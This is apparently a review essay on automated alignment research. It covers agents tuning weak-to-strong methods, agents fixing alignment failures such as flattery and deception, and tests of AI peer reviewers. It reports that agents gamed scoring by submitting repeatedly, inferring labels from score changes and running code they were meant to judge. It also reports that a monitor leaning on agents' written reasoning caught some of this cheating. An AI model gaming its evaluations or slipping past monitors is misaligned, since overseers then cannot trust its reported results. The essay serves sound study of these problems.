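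Carlsmith and Bowkis's team disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence, and that there may be no second chance after a serious mistake in a safety case. He is optimistic mainly about individual experiments, while the team's strongest objection is about the overall assessment.

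### Agents with a score to optimise

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents a problem with a clear measure of success. A weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn as much as possible from those labels. This imitates people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. The score is

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

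where "student" and "teacher" are the accuracies of the strong and weak models, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and scored 0.97.

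The gains carried over only partly. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, where it still scored about twice the human result. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, accuracy rose by half a point, which could be chance. Anthropic's announcement describes this idea as the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it was one that had scored 0.78, so the researchers may not have tested the best method at that scale.

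The 0.97 score is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit as many solutions as they liked for scoring. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Others changed one answer at a time and inferred the correct label from the change in the score. On the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but they had not predicted any of it. Some methods that exploited accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding data passed the out-of-distribution tests, so Wen and colleagues recommend checking agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

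One method that scored 0.93 was built on CCS. It trained a CCS probe on the strong model's activations and gave more weight to examples on which the probe and the weak teacher agreed. It also used the teacher's labels to decide which of the probe's two groups to call true. A method that is unreliable as a truth detector may therefore still be useful where correct labels are available to check the result. Replacing the CCS probe with a random probe would show how much the CCS probe contributed.

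### Ten measurable failures

In a larger study that followed in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, described each proposed method before seeing any result, trained the model for about half an hour, and shared their scores.

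Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The researchers measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect score a method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gets √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5, so agents had to improve on every benchmark to score well. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and nobody told them about an additional, held-out benchmark.

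The best methods covered between 26% (for flattery) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the distance. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always did better in audits where another AI simulated situations meant to provoke misbehaviour. Using several benchmarks mattered, because methods optimised on only one did not generalise. Similarly, when Anthropic had earlier trained a model on dilemmas resembling those in one of its tests, misbehaviour fell on that test but not in separate audits.

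The comparison with people is less informative. The researchers asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people had at most eight hours and one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Neither this comparison nor the one with the untrained model shows how well an existing method would have done after equally careful tuning.

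A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of the methods the researchers reported came from those 39. In most of them, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. However, the monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The team also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the agent had been optimising that score.

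Some evidence also suggests that agents tend to think alike. In the April study, agents that weren't given different starting points soon settled on a few similar ideas. In August, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers.

The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The researchers later dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to well-characterised failures. In the text, they replaced a statement that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works with a more modest one about evaluations specified in advance. The narrower wording fits the evidence better because people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and Bowkis and colleagues consider those choices the hardest part of the work to supervise.

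### Testing reviewers on known errors

If agents produce more research than people can read, other agents will have to help review it, and developers will need to know how good those reviewers are. Researchers have begun to measure this. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best systems for the two fields found 71% and 81% of them. Most systems raised few false alarms on unaltered copies, but with the same prompt, three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points.

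In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best system found 71 and all the systems together found 93, so it helps to combine reviewers that miss different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. This weakness is worrying for alignment research because the flaw in early work on CCS and sparse autoencoders was often a missing comparison.

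Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested judgement about experiments more directly. They took designs from published machine-learning papers and made a flawed copy of each, typically changing about 2% of the text. A model had to choose the sounder design twice, with the order reversed the second time. Claude Opus 5 was right both times for 77.9% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Human reviewers judged only about 86% of the pairs valid, so a judge that got every valid pair right and guessed on the rest would score about 90%. The researchers had also removed the easiest pairs. But when the models were wrong, they tended to favour flawed designs that looked specific, transparent or conventional. One model preferred a design that leaked information about the right answers because the design disclosed the leak.

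Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on finished research whose results are known but too recent to be in the agents' training data. Past reversals seem well suited to this. A reviewer could read the original CCS paper and propose the experiment most likely to change its conclusion. A good answer would be to add an irrelevant feature to the data and check whether the probe detects that feature instead. An agent could then run the experiment.

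It is difficult to test whether an AI reviewer could have predicted these downgrades, because current models have probably read the critiques. An older model might not have, but it would also be a weaker reviewer. There are also very few cases, and a reviewer that predicted trouble every time would appear to succeed in all of them. A fair test would need to include methods that held up, such as linear probes, and give credit only for identifying the specific weakness. It would also need to exclude reversals that came from a newer model, such as Astra.

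It may be more practical to reproduce the same kinds of flaw in new papers. Researchers could remove a random baseline, tune the older method carelessly, or choose the best probe by its test score, then mix the altered papers with sound ones. This would provide as many cases as they need, but only of mistakes people already know how to make. To look for less familiar ones, Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team uses its own agents to try to find them. But an error an agent hides on instruction may still differ from one it makes without noticing.
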